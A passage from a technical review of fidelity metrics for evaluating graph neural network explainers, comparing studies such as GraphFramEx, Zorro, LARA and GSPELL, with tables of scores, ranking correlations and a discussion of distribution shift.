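Fid− gives these explanations the same score. The explanation in the second row reverses the order of the two less likely classes, so it evidently leaves out something the model used to rank them. Someone who only wants to know why the model chose the first class may still prefer Fid−.

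Neither score measures what happens when the explanation is removed. *xAI-Drop* (2024) addresses this with two KL-divergence scores. KL-sufficiency compares the model's original output with its output on the explanation alone, and KL-necessity compares the original output with the output on the rest of the graph. A good explanation has low KL-sufficiency and high KL-necessity.

### Names and signs differ between papers

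Researchers use many names for the same two tests, and whether a high or low score is good depends on the metric. The table applies several of these metrics to the worked example, assuming that the predicted class is the true class.

| Score | What the model receives | Better when | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fid+ (probability) | Everything except the explanation | High | 0.21 |
| Comprehensiveness, in *BAGEL* | Everything except the explanation | High | 0.21 |
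| Probability of necessity | Everything except the explanation | High | 0 |
| Fid− (probability) | Only the explanation | Low | 0.05 |
| Sufficiency, in *BAGEL* | Only the explanation | Low | 0.05 |
| Faithfulness, in *GInX-Eval* | Only the explanation | High | 0.95 |
| Probability of sufficiency | Only the explanation | High | 1 |

*BAGEL* defines "sufficiency" as a drop in probability, so a good explanation scores near 0, whereas in the work of Tan and colleagues it scores near 1. Sparsity scores can also be misread, because Funke and colleagues report sparsity as an entropy, which is lower for sparser explanations.

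Some recent papers also swap the two tests. Proszewska and Siddharth describe fidelity+ as "also called sufficiency", although by the usual definition it measures necessity.

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) describes Fid+ as removing the important part, but its printed formula for Fid+ keeps that part, and its formula for Fid− removes it. The paper combines these swapped scores in the usual formula for the characterization score, which then ranks explanations in reverse. A perfect explanation, which preserves the class on its own and changes it when removed, would get a Fid+ of 0, a Fid− of 1 and the lowest possible characterization score. The swap may be only an error in the write-up, and the paper's main results use a different score.

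## How the field moved from motif matching to fidelity

Planted motifs and fidelity both entered GNN research in 2019. Ying and colleagues scored GNNExplainer against planted motifs, and Pope and colleagues adapted fidelity, a deletion test, from research on images. Motif matching was the usual test at first, but fidelity became common over the next few years because researchers wanted to test explainers on real graphs, which have no planted motifs to match.

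### Deletion tests for images

Researchers can find out which part of a picture an image classifier relies on by covering one area at a time and seeing how the prediction changes. They can test an explainer the same way, since covering the pixels it marked should make the prediction worse.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2019) introduced a stricter version called remove and retrain (ROAR). ROAR deletes the features that an explainer ranks highest, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy drops.

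*Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri, Rostami and colleagues, 2019) brought deletion tests to graphs. It adapted image explainers such as CAM and GradCAM to GNNs and evaluated them by fidelity and sparsity. A third measure, contrastivity, rewarded explainers whose explanations differed greatly between classes. Later work used it less, because two classes can depend on some of the same patterns.

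### The 2020 survey and SubgraphX

Pope and colleagues measured only the effect of removing an explanation. Yuan and colleagues' survey called this score Fid+ and added Fid−, which measures the effect of keeping the explanation and removing everything else. The survey also argued for judging explanations by how well they reflect the model's behavior, since checking them by eye is slow and subjective. It still recommended measuring accuracy against planted motifs, but only for synthetic datasets, where it considered the motifs "reasonable approximations of the ground truths".

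A revised version of the survey tests whether fidelity can distinguish explainers from a random selection of edges. The test covers seven explainers and six datasets, with one combination missing. At a sparsity of 0.7, the explainers beat the random selection in 34 of 41 cases on Fid+ and in 40 of 41 on Fid−. The survey presents such results as a sign that the metrics are correct.

Beating a random selection shows that an explainer's scores aren't just noise, but the explainer can still miss most of what the model used. *GInX-Eval* later found that many explainers don't beat a random selection after retraining. Fid+ and Fid− can also contradict each other. On BA-2Motifs, PGExplainer had a Fid+ of 0.11, far below the random selection's 0.49, but its Fid− of 0.02 was the best of the seven methods.

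Several of the same researchers used fidelity as their main quantitative test for a new explainer, SubgraphX. In *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) compared SubgraphX with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and a simpler search method. SubgraphX had the highest Fid+ in five of six experiments at similar levels of sparsity. On 50 molecules, its average Fid+ was 0.55, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer.

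This lead comes partly from how SubgraphX chooses its explanations. It looks for the subgraph that adds most to the model's output, averaged over random sets of surrounding nodes, and Fid+ measures something very similar.

Two of the five datasets had planted motifs, but Yuan and colleagues used the motifs only to judge drawings of the explanations. In one drawing, SubgraphX marked the house in a graph that the GNN had classified correctly. In another, it didn't mark the cycle in a graph that the GNN had misclassified. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the GNN had failed to recognize the cycle. They may well be right, but the drawing would look the same if SubgraphX had failed.

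### Zorro's three kinds of test

Funke and colleagues used both approaches to evaluate Zorro. They tested it by retraining on real graphs without ground truth, and against planted house motifs on a synthetic graph. They noted that each test relies on its own simplifying assumptions.

Their retraining test reverses the usual procedure. They added up the feature masks for all the training papers in Cora, kept only the highest-ranked features, and trained a new GCN on those. With ten features chosen using Zorro, the GCN reached 72% accuracy, compared with 79% with all 1,433. With 100 features, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The test shows which features are useful across the whole dataset, but it can't check the explanation of a single prediction.

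The three kinds of test disagreed about the older explainers. These are two of the results, with Zorro set to preserve the prediction in 98% of its random runs:

| Test | GNNExplainer | Plain gradients | Zorro |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDT-fidelity on Cora, with a GCN | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Precision against the planted houses | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

On Cora, plain gradients did no better than an empty explanation, but they easily beat GNNExplainer on the planted houses and also beat it in the retraining test. GNNExplainer's nearly equal feature weights probably helped it preserve predictions but made it poor at identifying the ten best features.

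Funke and colleagues warn that explainers may do well on simple synthetic data but fail on real data. Their own comparison can't fully separate the effect of the data from the effect of the test, because the scores in the table come from different data and different tests.

### GraphFramEx and the change in rankings

*GraphFramEx* (2022) proposes a framework designed to work on any graph dataset, with or without ground-truth explanations. It credits the 2020 survey with the first attempt at such a framework but criticizes the survey for leaving out simple baselines such as PageRank.

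On the usual synthetic datasets, the PageRank baseline had the highest accuracy and characterization score. On the ten real datasets, another baseline, plain gradients, had the best characterization score overall, even though its accuracy had been among the lowest on every synthetic dataset. PageRank was still good at finding sufficient explanations on real graphs, but not necessary ones.

A third explainer, GNNExplainer, was by far the best on a graph of eBay transactions with 289,000 nodes, where the task was to explain why a GNN had correctly flagged a transaction as fraudulent. *GraphFramEx* attributes this to GNNExplainer's separate masks for edges and features, which carry different information about fraud.

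Even on the ten public datasets, the best explainer depended on what it was asked to explain. Deleting one edge at a time scored best for explaining the model's own predictions with a fixed set of edges, though it took about 10,000 times as long as plain gradients. On five of the datasets, most explainers scored lower on wrong predictions than on correct ones, and only plain gradients still explained the model well when it was wrong.

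Funke and colleagues and *GraphFramEx* both found that rankings on synthetic data don't carry over to real data. In the first study, plain gradients did well on synthetic data and badly on real data, but *GraphFramEx* found the reverse. One likely reason is that Funke and colleagues used RDT-fidelity, which measures only sufficiency, while plain gradients did best on necessity in *GraphFramEx*. The first study also altered node features, whereas the second selected edges, so a good result on real data can mean different things in the two studies.

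### Whether fidelity agrees with planted motifs

If fidelity is to replace comparison with ground-truth explanations, it should rank explainers in roughly the same order. Researchers can check this only on datasets that have ground-truth explanations.

Tan and colleagues carried out the most direct test. They scored four explainers on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of molecules, once with $F_{NS}$ (their combination of necessity and sufficiency) and once against the ground truth. They then compared the rankings using two standard coefficients:

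$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is computed from every pair among the $n$ explainers. $C$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and $D$ is the number in opposite orders. Spearman's $\rho$ uses $d_i$, the difference between explainer $i$'s two ranks. Both coefficients are 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

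| Scores compared | Coefficient | BA-Shapes | Tree-Cycles | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F_{NS}$ and F1 | Kendall's τ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $F_{NS}$ and F1 | Spearman's ρ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $F_{NS}$ and accuracy | Kendall's τ | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| $F_{NS}$ and accuracy | Spearman's ρ | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that researchers can trust $F_{NS}$ to pick the better explainer when there is no ground truth. The coefficients are high, but each compares two rankings of only four explainers. Two random rankings of four items are identical one time in 24, and swapping two adjacent items in one ranking lowers $\tau$ from 1 to 0.67. On BA-Shapes, the second and third explainers had $F_{NS}$ scores of 56.5% and 55.9%, so the perfect agreement there depends on a difference of 0.6 percentage points.

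The datasets also favored agreement between fidelity and the answer key, which ought to agree when a model has learned the planted rule. The GNNs classified about 98% of cases correctly on all three, and the researchers had kept only molecules whose class matched a known chemical pattern. On CiteSeer, a real citation network, the same kind of GNN reached only 71%, and nobody could repeat the test there because CiteSeer has no answer key.

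Other papers contain the numbers for similar comparisons, but not the agreement itself. Yuan and colleagues score five explainers on BA-Shapes in their survey. GNN-LRP, GNN-GI and DeepLift all divide a prediction into contributions from parts of the input.

| Explainer | AUC against the motif | Fid+ | Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-LRP | 0.92 | 0.34 | −0.003 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.88 | 0.29 | −0.002 |
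| GNN-GI | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| PGExplainer | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| DeepLift | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.28 |

Only GNN-GI and PGExplainer swap ranks, so $\tau$ is 0.8 for both Fid+ and Fid−. This result, from a partly different set of explainers, supports the conclusion of Tan and colleagues.

The results from Funke and colleagues don't. On their synthetic graph, the six explainers other than Zorro had these scores:

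| Explainer | Precision against the houses | RDT-fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients multiplied by the input | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Plain gradients | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| SubgraphX | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| PGExplainer | 0.19 | 0.58 |

The two measures put seven of the 15 pairs in the same order and eight in opposite orders, for a $\tau$ of about −0.07. The most precise of the six had almost the same RDT-fidelity as an empty explanation, which scored 0.55. Whether fidelity agrees with planted motifs evidently depends on which version researchers use.

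#### The Tree-Cycles results

Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues (2023), in *Distill n' Explain*, provide another case of disagreement. Their explainer, DnX, trains a simple linear GNN to imitate the original one and then explains the imitation. FastDnX is a quicker version. These are the results for a GCN on Tree-Cycles, where accuracy is the share of the motif's nodes that the explainer found:

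| Explainer | Accuracy | Fid− as printed |
|---|---|---|
| PGMExplainer | 94.1% | −0.677 |
| PGExplainer | 92.4% | −0.830 |
| FastDnX | 87.3% | −0.240 |
| DnX | 83.3% | −0.230 |
| GNNExplainer | 77.2% | −0.810 |

PGMExplainer is the most accurate, but it doesn't rank first on Fid− under either rule for comparing scores. Pereira and colleagues count the Fid− closest to zero as the best, which puts DnX first. Under the survey's rule that lower is better, PGExplainer would come first.

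The negative signs are suspicious. Fid− is the GNN's accuracy on the full graph minus its accuracy on the explanations alone, so a value of −0.83 would mean that the GCN classified at most 17% of the nodes correctly from the full graph. Pereira and colleagues report accuracy of at least 95% for most of their models. If the signs are reversed, the values are losses of accuracy, and DnX has the smallest.

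The accuracy ranking isn't necessarily correct, because a method can find most of a motif without using the GNN. Pereira and colleagues also tried a baseline that never runs the GNN and scores each node by the short paths that connect it to the node being explained. It found 95.9% of the motif nodes on Tree-Cycles, more than any of the five explainers. It also reached 93.0% and 99.6% on two of the benchmarks that Faber and colleagues had designed to be harder to guess.

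Fidelity did not separate the five explainers on their version of BA-Shapes. All five had a Fid− of 0.035, although their accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 99.6%. The gaps were also small on real citation networks. At a sparsity of 0.5 on Cora, the five scores ranged from 0 to 0.014, which is too narrow to say much about which explainer is better.

Fidelity scores and scores against planted motifs often agree when the GNN has learned the planted rule, but not always. In *GraphFramEx*, PageRank did best on both scores on synthetic data, but a different explainer had the best fidelity on real data. Agreement on synthetic graphs therefore doesn't show that the explainer with the best fidelity on a real graph is the right one.

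### Practice in 2026

Proszewska and Siddharth list what 19 earlier works measured as part of their AIM framework (2026). Grouping those works by the publication years in the list gives these counts:

| Years | Works | Use ground truth | Measure sufficiency or necessity | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021–2022 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| 2023–2025 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 11 | 16 | 8 |

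The list leaves out the 2020 survey and the work by Pope and colleagues, so the change was less abrupt than it looks from the first two rows. The general direction is still clear, because every listed work since 2023 measures sufficiency or necessity, and most don't use ground truth.

Only seven of the 19 works measure necessity, while many more measure sufficiency. The evaluations also tend to compare several explainers on one model, and only five works compare explanations across models.

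Work on evaluation without ground truth continues. Perotti and colleagues published another framework for it in July 2026.

Researchers still use planted motifs. Longa and colleagues' 2025 comparison used ground truth alongside sufficiency and necessity, as does AIM. Two of AIM's ten metrics compare explanations with ground truth where it exists, one for single predictions and one for the general patterns a model has learned. Proszewska and Siddharth call this comparison a direct measure of quality and rely on sufficiency and necessity for datasets without ground truth.

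## What fidelity has shown on ogbn-arxiv

Agarwal and colleagues scored seven explainers on ogbn-arxiv in *Probing GNN Explainers* (AISTATS 2022). In 2023, Rong and colleagues tested their own explainer on the same dataset. They were apparently unaware of the earlier results, since they describe their work as the first benchmark of explanations on a graph this large. The two teams explained different models, removed different parts of the graph and measured different outputs, so scores can't be compared across the two studies.

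### Seven explainers and two random baselines

The model in the 2022 study was a three-layer GraphSAGE, a GNN that applies separate weights to a node's own representation and to those of its neighbors. It classified 66.1% of the test papers correctly, compared with 71.7% for the baseline GCN. For each test paper, the explainers kept the top quarter of the paper's features or links. The score is the distance-based version of unfaithfulness, so lower is better. Two baselines selected features or links at random.

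| Method | What it selects | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | Features | 0.529 |
| Plain gradients | Features | 0.528 |
| Integrated Gradients | Features | 0.528 |
| GraphLIME | Features | 0.260 |
| Random edges | Links | 0.431 |
| GraphMASK | Links | 0.586 |
| GNNExplainer | Links | 0.430 |
| PGMExplainer | Neighbors | 0.413 |
| PGExplainer | Links | 0.338 |

Random edges score 0.431. A removal would produce this distance if it moved 30.5 percentage points of probability from one class to another, since two of the 40 probabilities would each change by 0.305 and $\sqrt{0.305^2 + 0.305^2} \approx 0.431$. The standard errors are 0.003 or less, so a gap of 0.02 is unlikely to be due to chance.

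### The tie with random edges

GNNExplainer's score differs from that of random edges by 0.001, which is less than the standard error. GNNExplainer runs a separate optimization for every prediction, but a random quarter of the edges preserved the model's output just as well.

PGExplainer reached 0.338 with the same share of the links, so better selections existed and the score was sensitive enough to detect them. This is evidence against explaining the tie by redundant citations, which would make any selection as good as any other because many sets of links would be enough for the prediction. The cut-off may have lowered GNNExplainer's score, because GNNExplainer looks for a set of partial weights that work together, and the links with the highest weights don't necessarily work well on their own.

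GraphMASK did clearly worse than chance, possibly because it learns which messages can be replaced with a constant, while the test removes links without replacing them.

The methods rank differently on other datasets. PGExplainer was the best of the link-based methods on ogbn-arxiv, but on Cora, PubMed and CiteSeer its unfaithfulness was more than 20 times that of random edges. GraphMASK, the worst method on ogbn-arxiv, was the best on two graphs of bank customers. Random edges had the lowest average unfaithfulness of any method across all the node-classification datasets, so ogbn-arxiv is one of the datasets on which explainers did comparatively well.

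Agarwal and colleagues also measured instability, which is how much an explanation changes when the paper's features or links change slightly. Two independent random selections that each keep a quarter of the items differ on $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 37.5\%$ of them, and random features did score 0.375. GraphLIME scored 0.374, GNNExplainer 0.376 and PGExplainer 0.381, so their selections changed about as much as if they had been redrawn at random.

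The alterations may have been too large for a fair test. The researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to about a tenth of the features, which is probably a big change for an average of word vectors. GraphMASK was the most stable method, at 0.125, and the least faithful. An explainer that always marked the same links would be perfectly stable, regardless of the model's predictions.

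### Comparing links with features

GraphLIME's score, the lowest in the table, doesn't show that features explain predictions better than links, because the two kinds of explanation are scored by removing different things. Scoring a feature explanation sets 96 of the paper's own 128 features to zero and leaves its links and its neighbors' features unchanged. Scoring a link explanation removes about ten of an average paper's 13.7 links and leaves all the features unchanged. The two removals do different amounts of damage even when chosen at random, with baseline scores of 0.529 for features and 0.431 for links.

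The mathematical bounds that Agarwal and colleagues derive for unfaithfulness reflect the same difference:

$$U_{\text{features}} \le \gamma_{\text{own}}\,\frac{1+|\mathcal{K}|}{|\mathcal{K}|}\,\lVert (1-r_u)\circ x_u \rVert_2, \qquad U_{\text{links}} \le \gamma_{\text{nbr}}\,\frac{1+|\mathcal{K}|}{|\mathcal{K}|}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$$

$x_u$ is the paper's feature list, $r_u$ is the mask with a 1 for each feature kept, and $\Delta$ is the change in the neighbors' representations when links disappear. $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of altered copies used in the score. The constant $\gamma_{\text{own}}$ grows with the weights the model applies to a node's own representation, and $\gamma_{\text{nbr}}$ grows with the weights it applies to neighbors. If a model relies mainly on a paper's own text, removing links can't change its output much, even if the explainer chose them badly.

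Comparing each explainer with a random selection of the same kind makes more sense. GraphLIME's unfaithfulness is 51% lower than that of random features. PGExplainer's is 22% lower than that of random edges, and PGMExplainer's is only 4% lower. The two gradient methods match random features. In all, three of the seven explainers do no better than chance, and a fourth does worse.

This comparison depends on knowing what each explainer selected. GNNExplainer can mark both features and links, and one of the paper's charts groups it with the feature methods. Compared with random features, it would look 19% better than chance. However, the researchers evidently tested the links it marked, since its scores follow those of random edges on other datasets too. On a graph of criminal defendants, for instance, GNNExplainer scored 0.042, random edges 0.040 and random features 0.312.

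GraphLIME's result also shows a limit of the score. The 32 features it selects preserve the model's output better than any other selection in the study, but a reader can learn nothing about the paper from them, because individual features in ogbn-arxiv have no meaning.

### An explainer trained on removals

Rong and colleagues' explainer, LARA ("learn removal-based attribution"), is a neural network that learns from many predictions and can then explain a new one without a search. For each paper, it produces two lists of about 20 numbers, $p$ for the paper's influence on others and $t$ for others' influence on it. The importance of neighbor $j$ for paper $i$ is the dot product of $p_j$ and $t_i$. Because each paper has two different lists, $j$ can be important for $i$ even if $i$ is not important for $j$.

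The network should learn to predict the removal-based attribution, but computing that exactly would take far too many runs. In each round, the researchers therefore split the neighborhood at random into a part with $j$ and a part without it, update a running average of the difference between the GNN's outputs on the two parts, and train the network to predict that average.

#### Mutual information in large neighborhoods

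Rong and colleagues chose this target because they distrusted the usual one. GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and OrphicX all maximize some form of mutual information, which here measures how much the GNN's output on the selected part reveals about its original prediction.

To see whether mutual information tracks fidelity, they drew 100 random pairs of a node and a subset of its neighbors, and plotted each subset's mutual information against its Fid+. The two rose together on BA-Community, a synthetic graph made from two copies of BA-Shapes. The relationship was much less evident on ogbn-arxiv, where neighborhoods are larger. Removal-based attribution followed Fid+ more closely there than mutual information did.

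The evidence consists of scatter plots without a correlation coefficient, and the two graphs differ in many ways besides the size of their neighborhoods. The choice of Fid+ also matters, because the mutual information of a subset depends on what the GNN predicts from that subset alone, whereas Fid+ depends on what the GNN predicts when the subset is removed. When citations are redundant, a subset can be sufficient without being necessary, so the two measures should agree less as neighborhoods grow. The removal-based score had an advantage in this comparison because half of its formula is already a deletion test.

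#### Scores above 1

Rong and colleagues compared LARA with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, OrphicX and GraphSVX, which divides the credit for a prediction among neighbors using a rule from game theory. On ogbn-arxiv, LARA had the best Fid+ and Fid− overall. They report these comparisons as curves, but they give averages for one experiment, which tested whether LARA needs two lists of numbers per paper:

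| Version | Fid+ | Fid− |
|---|---|---|
| One list per paper | 1.18 | 0.16 |
| Two lists per paper (LARA) | 1.54 | 0.02 |

A probability can't fall by 1.54, so these scores must use some other output of the GNN. Neither the main text nor the appendix identifies it. If it is the logarithm of the probability, deleting the selected neighbors divided the probability of the class by about 4.7 in a typical case ($e^{1.54} \approx 4.7$). The output could also be the logits, the raw class scores that the model converts into probabilities. A drop of 1.54 would then not correspond to any particular change in probability, because lowering all 40 logits by the same amount leaves every probability unchanged. Either way, comparing 1.54 with the Fid+ values of other studies would be a mistake.

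The Fid− of 0.02 is an average over sparsities from 0.3 to 0.7, so the explanations contained between 30% and 70% of the neighborhood, or very roughly 60 to 130 papers for a two-layer model on ogbn-arxiv. An explanation of this size should preserve most predictions even if the explainer ranks the papers poorly. Rong and colleagues didn't compare LARA with a random selection of papers, so we can't tell how much of the low score is due to LARA. GNNExplainer is also a weak baseline if it is no better than chance, as in the 2022 study.

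They define a paper's neighborhood to include the paper itself, so an explainer can select the paper it is supposed to explain. Part of a high Fid+ could then come from deleting that paper's own features rather than its citations.

The GNN, a two-layer model trained with GraphSAINT on sampled pieces of the graph, was also a poor classifier. It classified 50% of the test papers correctly, while a plain neural network in the tests by Hu and colleagues reached 55.5% without using citations. An explainer can describe a poor model faithfully, but these results may not apply to the more accurate GNNs that people would want to use.

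#### Training on the quantity that is scored

LARA's training target turns out to be fidelity itself. If $N$ is the whole neighborhood and $S$ is a set that contains neighbor $j$, each difference in the average is $f(S) - f(N \setminus S)$. Adding and subtracting the output on the full neighborhood, $f(N)$, gives

$$\phi_{j \to i} = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni j}\Big[\underbrace{\big(f(N) - f(N \setminus S)\big)}_{\text{Fid+ of } S} - \underbrace{\big(f(N) - f(S)\big)}_{\text{Fid− of } S}\Big]$$

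A neighbor's attribution is therefore the average of Fid+ minus Fid− over all the sets that contain it. Rong and colleagues present this as a theoretical guarantee that selecting neighbors with high attributions leads to high expected fidelity. This definition also means they trained LARA on the quantity they later used to compare it with other explainers.

LARA is also trained and evaluated on selections of similar size. Most subsets of a large neighborhood contain about half of it, so LARA learns mainly from selections of that size. The scores are averaged over sparsities from 0.3 to 0.7, a range centered on one half. A person would probably prefer an explanation with five or ten papers, but selections that small have almost no weight in the training target.

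LARA has to predict attributions for papers it was not trained on, and the score for a set of top-ranked neighbors is not simply the sum of their individual attributions, so its training does not give it the test answers. Other explainers, such as GNNExplainer and Zorro, also optimize something close to a fidelity score. Training on fidelity would be the right thing to do if it measured faithfulness perfectly.

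An explainer trained on fidelity also learns any flaws in the metric. If deleting certain papers confuses the GNN for reasons unrelated to its normal predictions, LARA will learn to rank those papers highly, and its fidelity will rise. A good score then shows that the training worked, but not whether fidelity was the right target. The same objection applies to another experiment, in which Rong and colleagues trained a version of LARA on mutual information instead. Its fidelity on ogbn-arxiv was consistently worse, as we would expect from an explainer that wasn't trained to maximize fidelity.

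A fair check would use a test that played no part in the training. Rong and colleagues ran such a test only on synthetic graphs, where they compared LARA's explanations with the planted motifs. LARA's AUC was 0.913 on BA-2Motifs and 0.641 on Tree-Cycles, but 0.475 on BA-Community and 0.466 on BA-Shapes, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random scores. The low numbers may be due to the setup. GNNExplainer also got only 0.448 on BA-Shapes, compared with the 0.88 that Yuan and colleagues measured, perhaps because Rong and colleagues score nodes instead of edges.

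#### Running times

LARA's advantage in speed doesn't depend on what fidelity measures. These are the times in seconds to explain different numbers of papers from ogbn-arxiv on one graphics card:

| Papers explained | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | LARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.3 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 36 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 1,186 | 490 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 12,101 | 3,535 | 417 |

Explaining 100,000 papers would take about seven minutes with LARA, an hour with PGExplainer and more than three hours with GNNExplainer. LARA handled 238 papers per second, compared with 78 for OrphicX, the next fastest method. LARA was therefore about 3.1 times as fast, a little less than the 3.5 times in the paper's abstract. The times appear to leave out the training that LARA, PGExplainer and OrphicX need beforehand, which matters less as the number of papers grows.

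### Random subgraphs in homophilic text graphs

Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues (2025) provide a random baseline for selections as large as LARA's in *From Nodes to Narratives*. They tested explainers on graphs whose nodes have texts attached, including Cora, WikiCS (a set of linked Wikipedia articles) and a network of Amazon products. They didn't use ogbn-arxiv, but Cora and WikiCS resemble it in that linked items tend to share a subject.

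Baghershahi and colleagues' own explainer, GSPELL, converts the GNN's internal representation of each node into a form that a large language model can take as input alongside text. The explanation consists of the neighbors that the language model selects as supporting the predicted class. As a baseline, they selected a random half of the node's computation tree, which lists every path that can carry a message to the node.

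The table shows their version of fidelity, the share of nodes for which a GCN predicts the same class from the explanation alone. The average number of nodes in an explanation is in parentheses.

| Explanation | Cora | WikiCS | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The node alone | 77.5% (1) | 72.3% (1) | 67.8% (1) |
| Random half | 93.7% (19) | 93.3% (995) | 91.0% (7) |
| GNNExplainer | 96.5% (18) | 99.0% (1,931) | 94.5% (6) |
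| PGExplainer | 82.0% (9) | 90.6% (296) | 73.8% (5) |
| GSPELL | 86.5% (2) | 86.5% (13) | 91.1% (4) |
| Language model without the GNN's representations | 94.5% (3) | 91.4% (21) | 86.0% (5) |

On Cora, GNNExplainer's selections were about the same size as the random ones and preserved only 2.8 percentage points more of the predictions. Its 99.0% on WikiCS is even less impressive because it kept roughly 97% of the tree, which has about 1,990 nodes if a random half contains 995. On a fourth dataset, a graph of political statements, every method scored 100%, including the one that kept only the node itself.

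Homophily makes random selections look good. Suppose that a model predicts whichever class most of a paper's neighbors belong to, and that ten of its 14 neighbors are in class $c$. A random seven of them will still have a majority for $c$ unless all four of the others are among the seven, which happens in

$$\binom{10}{3} \Big/ \binom{14}{7} = \frac{120}{3432} \approx 3.5\%$$

of cases. The random selection preserves the prediction 96.5% of the time, although it contains no information about how the model works. With three neighbors instead of seven, the figure falls to 82%. Small selections therefore leave much more room for a good explainer to prove itself.

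Removing the explanation can be a better test. When Baghershahi and colleagues removed GNNExplainer's selections on Cora, the GCN's accuracy fell by 15.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for random selections of the same size. So GNNExplainer had found something on Cora that was barely visible in its score for preserving predictions. On WikiCS, both removals lowered accuracy by 13.1 points. This was almost inevitable, because both selections contained nearly the whole tree and so were nearly identical.

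The last row of the table casts the most doubt on fidelity. This language model received the texts and the GNN's predicted class but none of the GNN's internal representations. On Cora, it preserved more of the predictions than GSPELL or PGExplainer did (94.5%, with about three nodes), though GSPELL did better on Amazon, with 91.1% against 86.0%. Baghershahi and colleagues argue that such an explanation is wrong in principle, because it would be the same for any other model that made the same predictions. It can still get high fidelity, since a neighbor on the right subject usually supports the predicted class in a homophilic graph.

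Random selections of half the neighborhood might do equally well on ogbn-arxiv, though the 2022 results suggest that smaller selections don't. In those results, keeping a random quarter of a paper's links changed the model's output by 0.431, so a quarter was far from a perfect substitute for all of them. The two scores aren't equivalent, because the predicted class can stay the same even when the probabilities change a lot.

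### Fidelity to a rule

Some researchers use "fidelity" for a test that doesn't remove anything. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains a whole class with written rules, rather than one prediction with a subgraph. The method looks for exemplars, nodes that the GNN represents much like many other nodes of the same predicted class. A language model then writes a short program that should return "true" for the nodes an exemplar stands for and "false" for others, revises the program after seeing its mistakes, and translates it into plain English.

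Armgaan and colleagues use fidelity to mean a rule's agreement with the GNN's predictions. Suppose a rule for ogbn-arxiv assigned a paper to machine learning whenever more than 60% of its neighbors were machine-learning papers. If the rule and the GNN agreed on 90 of 100 papers, the rule's fidelity would be 90%. Measuring this wouldn't require deleting citations or choosing what to replace them with. But the rule would match the GNN just as often if the GNN had classified those 90 papers from their abstracts alone.

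## When removal produces graphs the model never saw

Fidelity scores come from running a model on graphs with parts missing. A GNN learns from complete graphs, and we can't predict from high accuracy on those how it will behave on a graph that has lost three quarters of its edges. If the output changes, the missing edges may have mattered, or the model may handle such a graph badly. Researchers call the altered graphs out-of-distribution, and their difference from the training graphs a distribution shift.

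### Two models with the same reasons and different scores

Suppose every paper in a training set has at least eight links. Two GNNs, P and Q, both predict the most common class among a paper's neighbors when the paper has at least eight links. When it has fewer, P still does this, but Q predicts machine learning, the most common class overall. Both models therefore fit the training set equally well.

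The paper to explain has 12 neighbors, nine in databases and three in machine learning. An explainer marks three of the database papers.

| Input | Prediction of P | Prediction of Q |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 links | Databases | Databases |
| All except the three marked links | Databases | Databases |
| Only the three marked links | Databases | Machine learning |

The accuracy version of Fid− is 0 for P, the best possible value, and 1 for Q, the worst. Both models classified the paper for the same reason, so the explanation is equally good or bad for both. The difference in Fid− comes from a rule that affects no prediction on a real paper.

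*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical version of the problem. The example uses random graphs with 100 nodes and about 1,000 edges, and a share $q$ of the graphs also have a ring added through all their nodes. A model predicts class 1 if a graph contains the ring and has at least 500 edges. The ring is the right explanation for class 1. Removing it turns every class 1 prediction into class 0, so Fid+ is $q$. Keeping only the ring leaves 100 edges, too few for class 1, so Fid− is also $q$, and the difference between the two scores is 0.

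Zheng and colleagues calculate that a random selection of more than 500 edges gets a difference of $2q - 1$, which is higher than the ring's whenever $q$ is above one half. That seems too high, because a random half of the edges almost never contains the whole ring, so both scores should again be $q$ and the difference 0. Even with that correction, the metric is flawed because it rates a perfect explanation no better than a random one.

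### Opposite errors in Fid+ and Fid−

Distribution shift rarely affects Fid+ and Fid− equally, because they remove different amounts of the graph. At a sparsity of 0.75, the Fid+ test deletes a quarter of the edges and the Fid− test deletes the other three quarters, so the graph in the Fid− test is usually less like the training data. The reverse is true when the explanation contains most of the graph.

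An unfamiliar graph often lowers the probability of the original class. Such a drop makes a good explanation look insufficient in the Fid− test, but it makes a bad explanation look necessary in the Fid+ test.

Zheng and colleagues picked one molecule and one BA-2Motifs graph and compared the answer key with a decoy that lacks the information about the class:

| Graph | Score | Answer key | Decoy | Better when |
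|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule | Fid+ | 0.619 | 0.697 | High |
| Molecule | Fid− | 0.627 | −0.030 | Low |
| BA-2Motifs | Fid+ | −0.012 | −0.010 | High |
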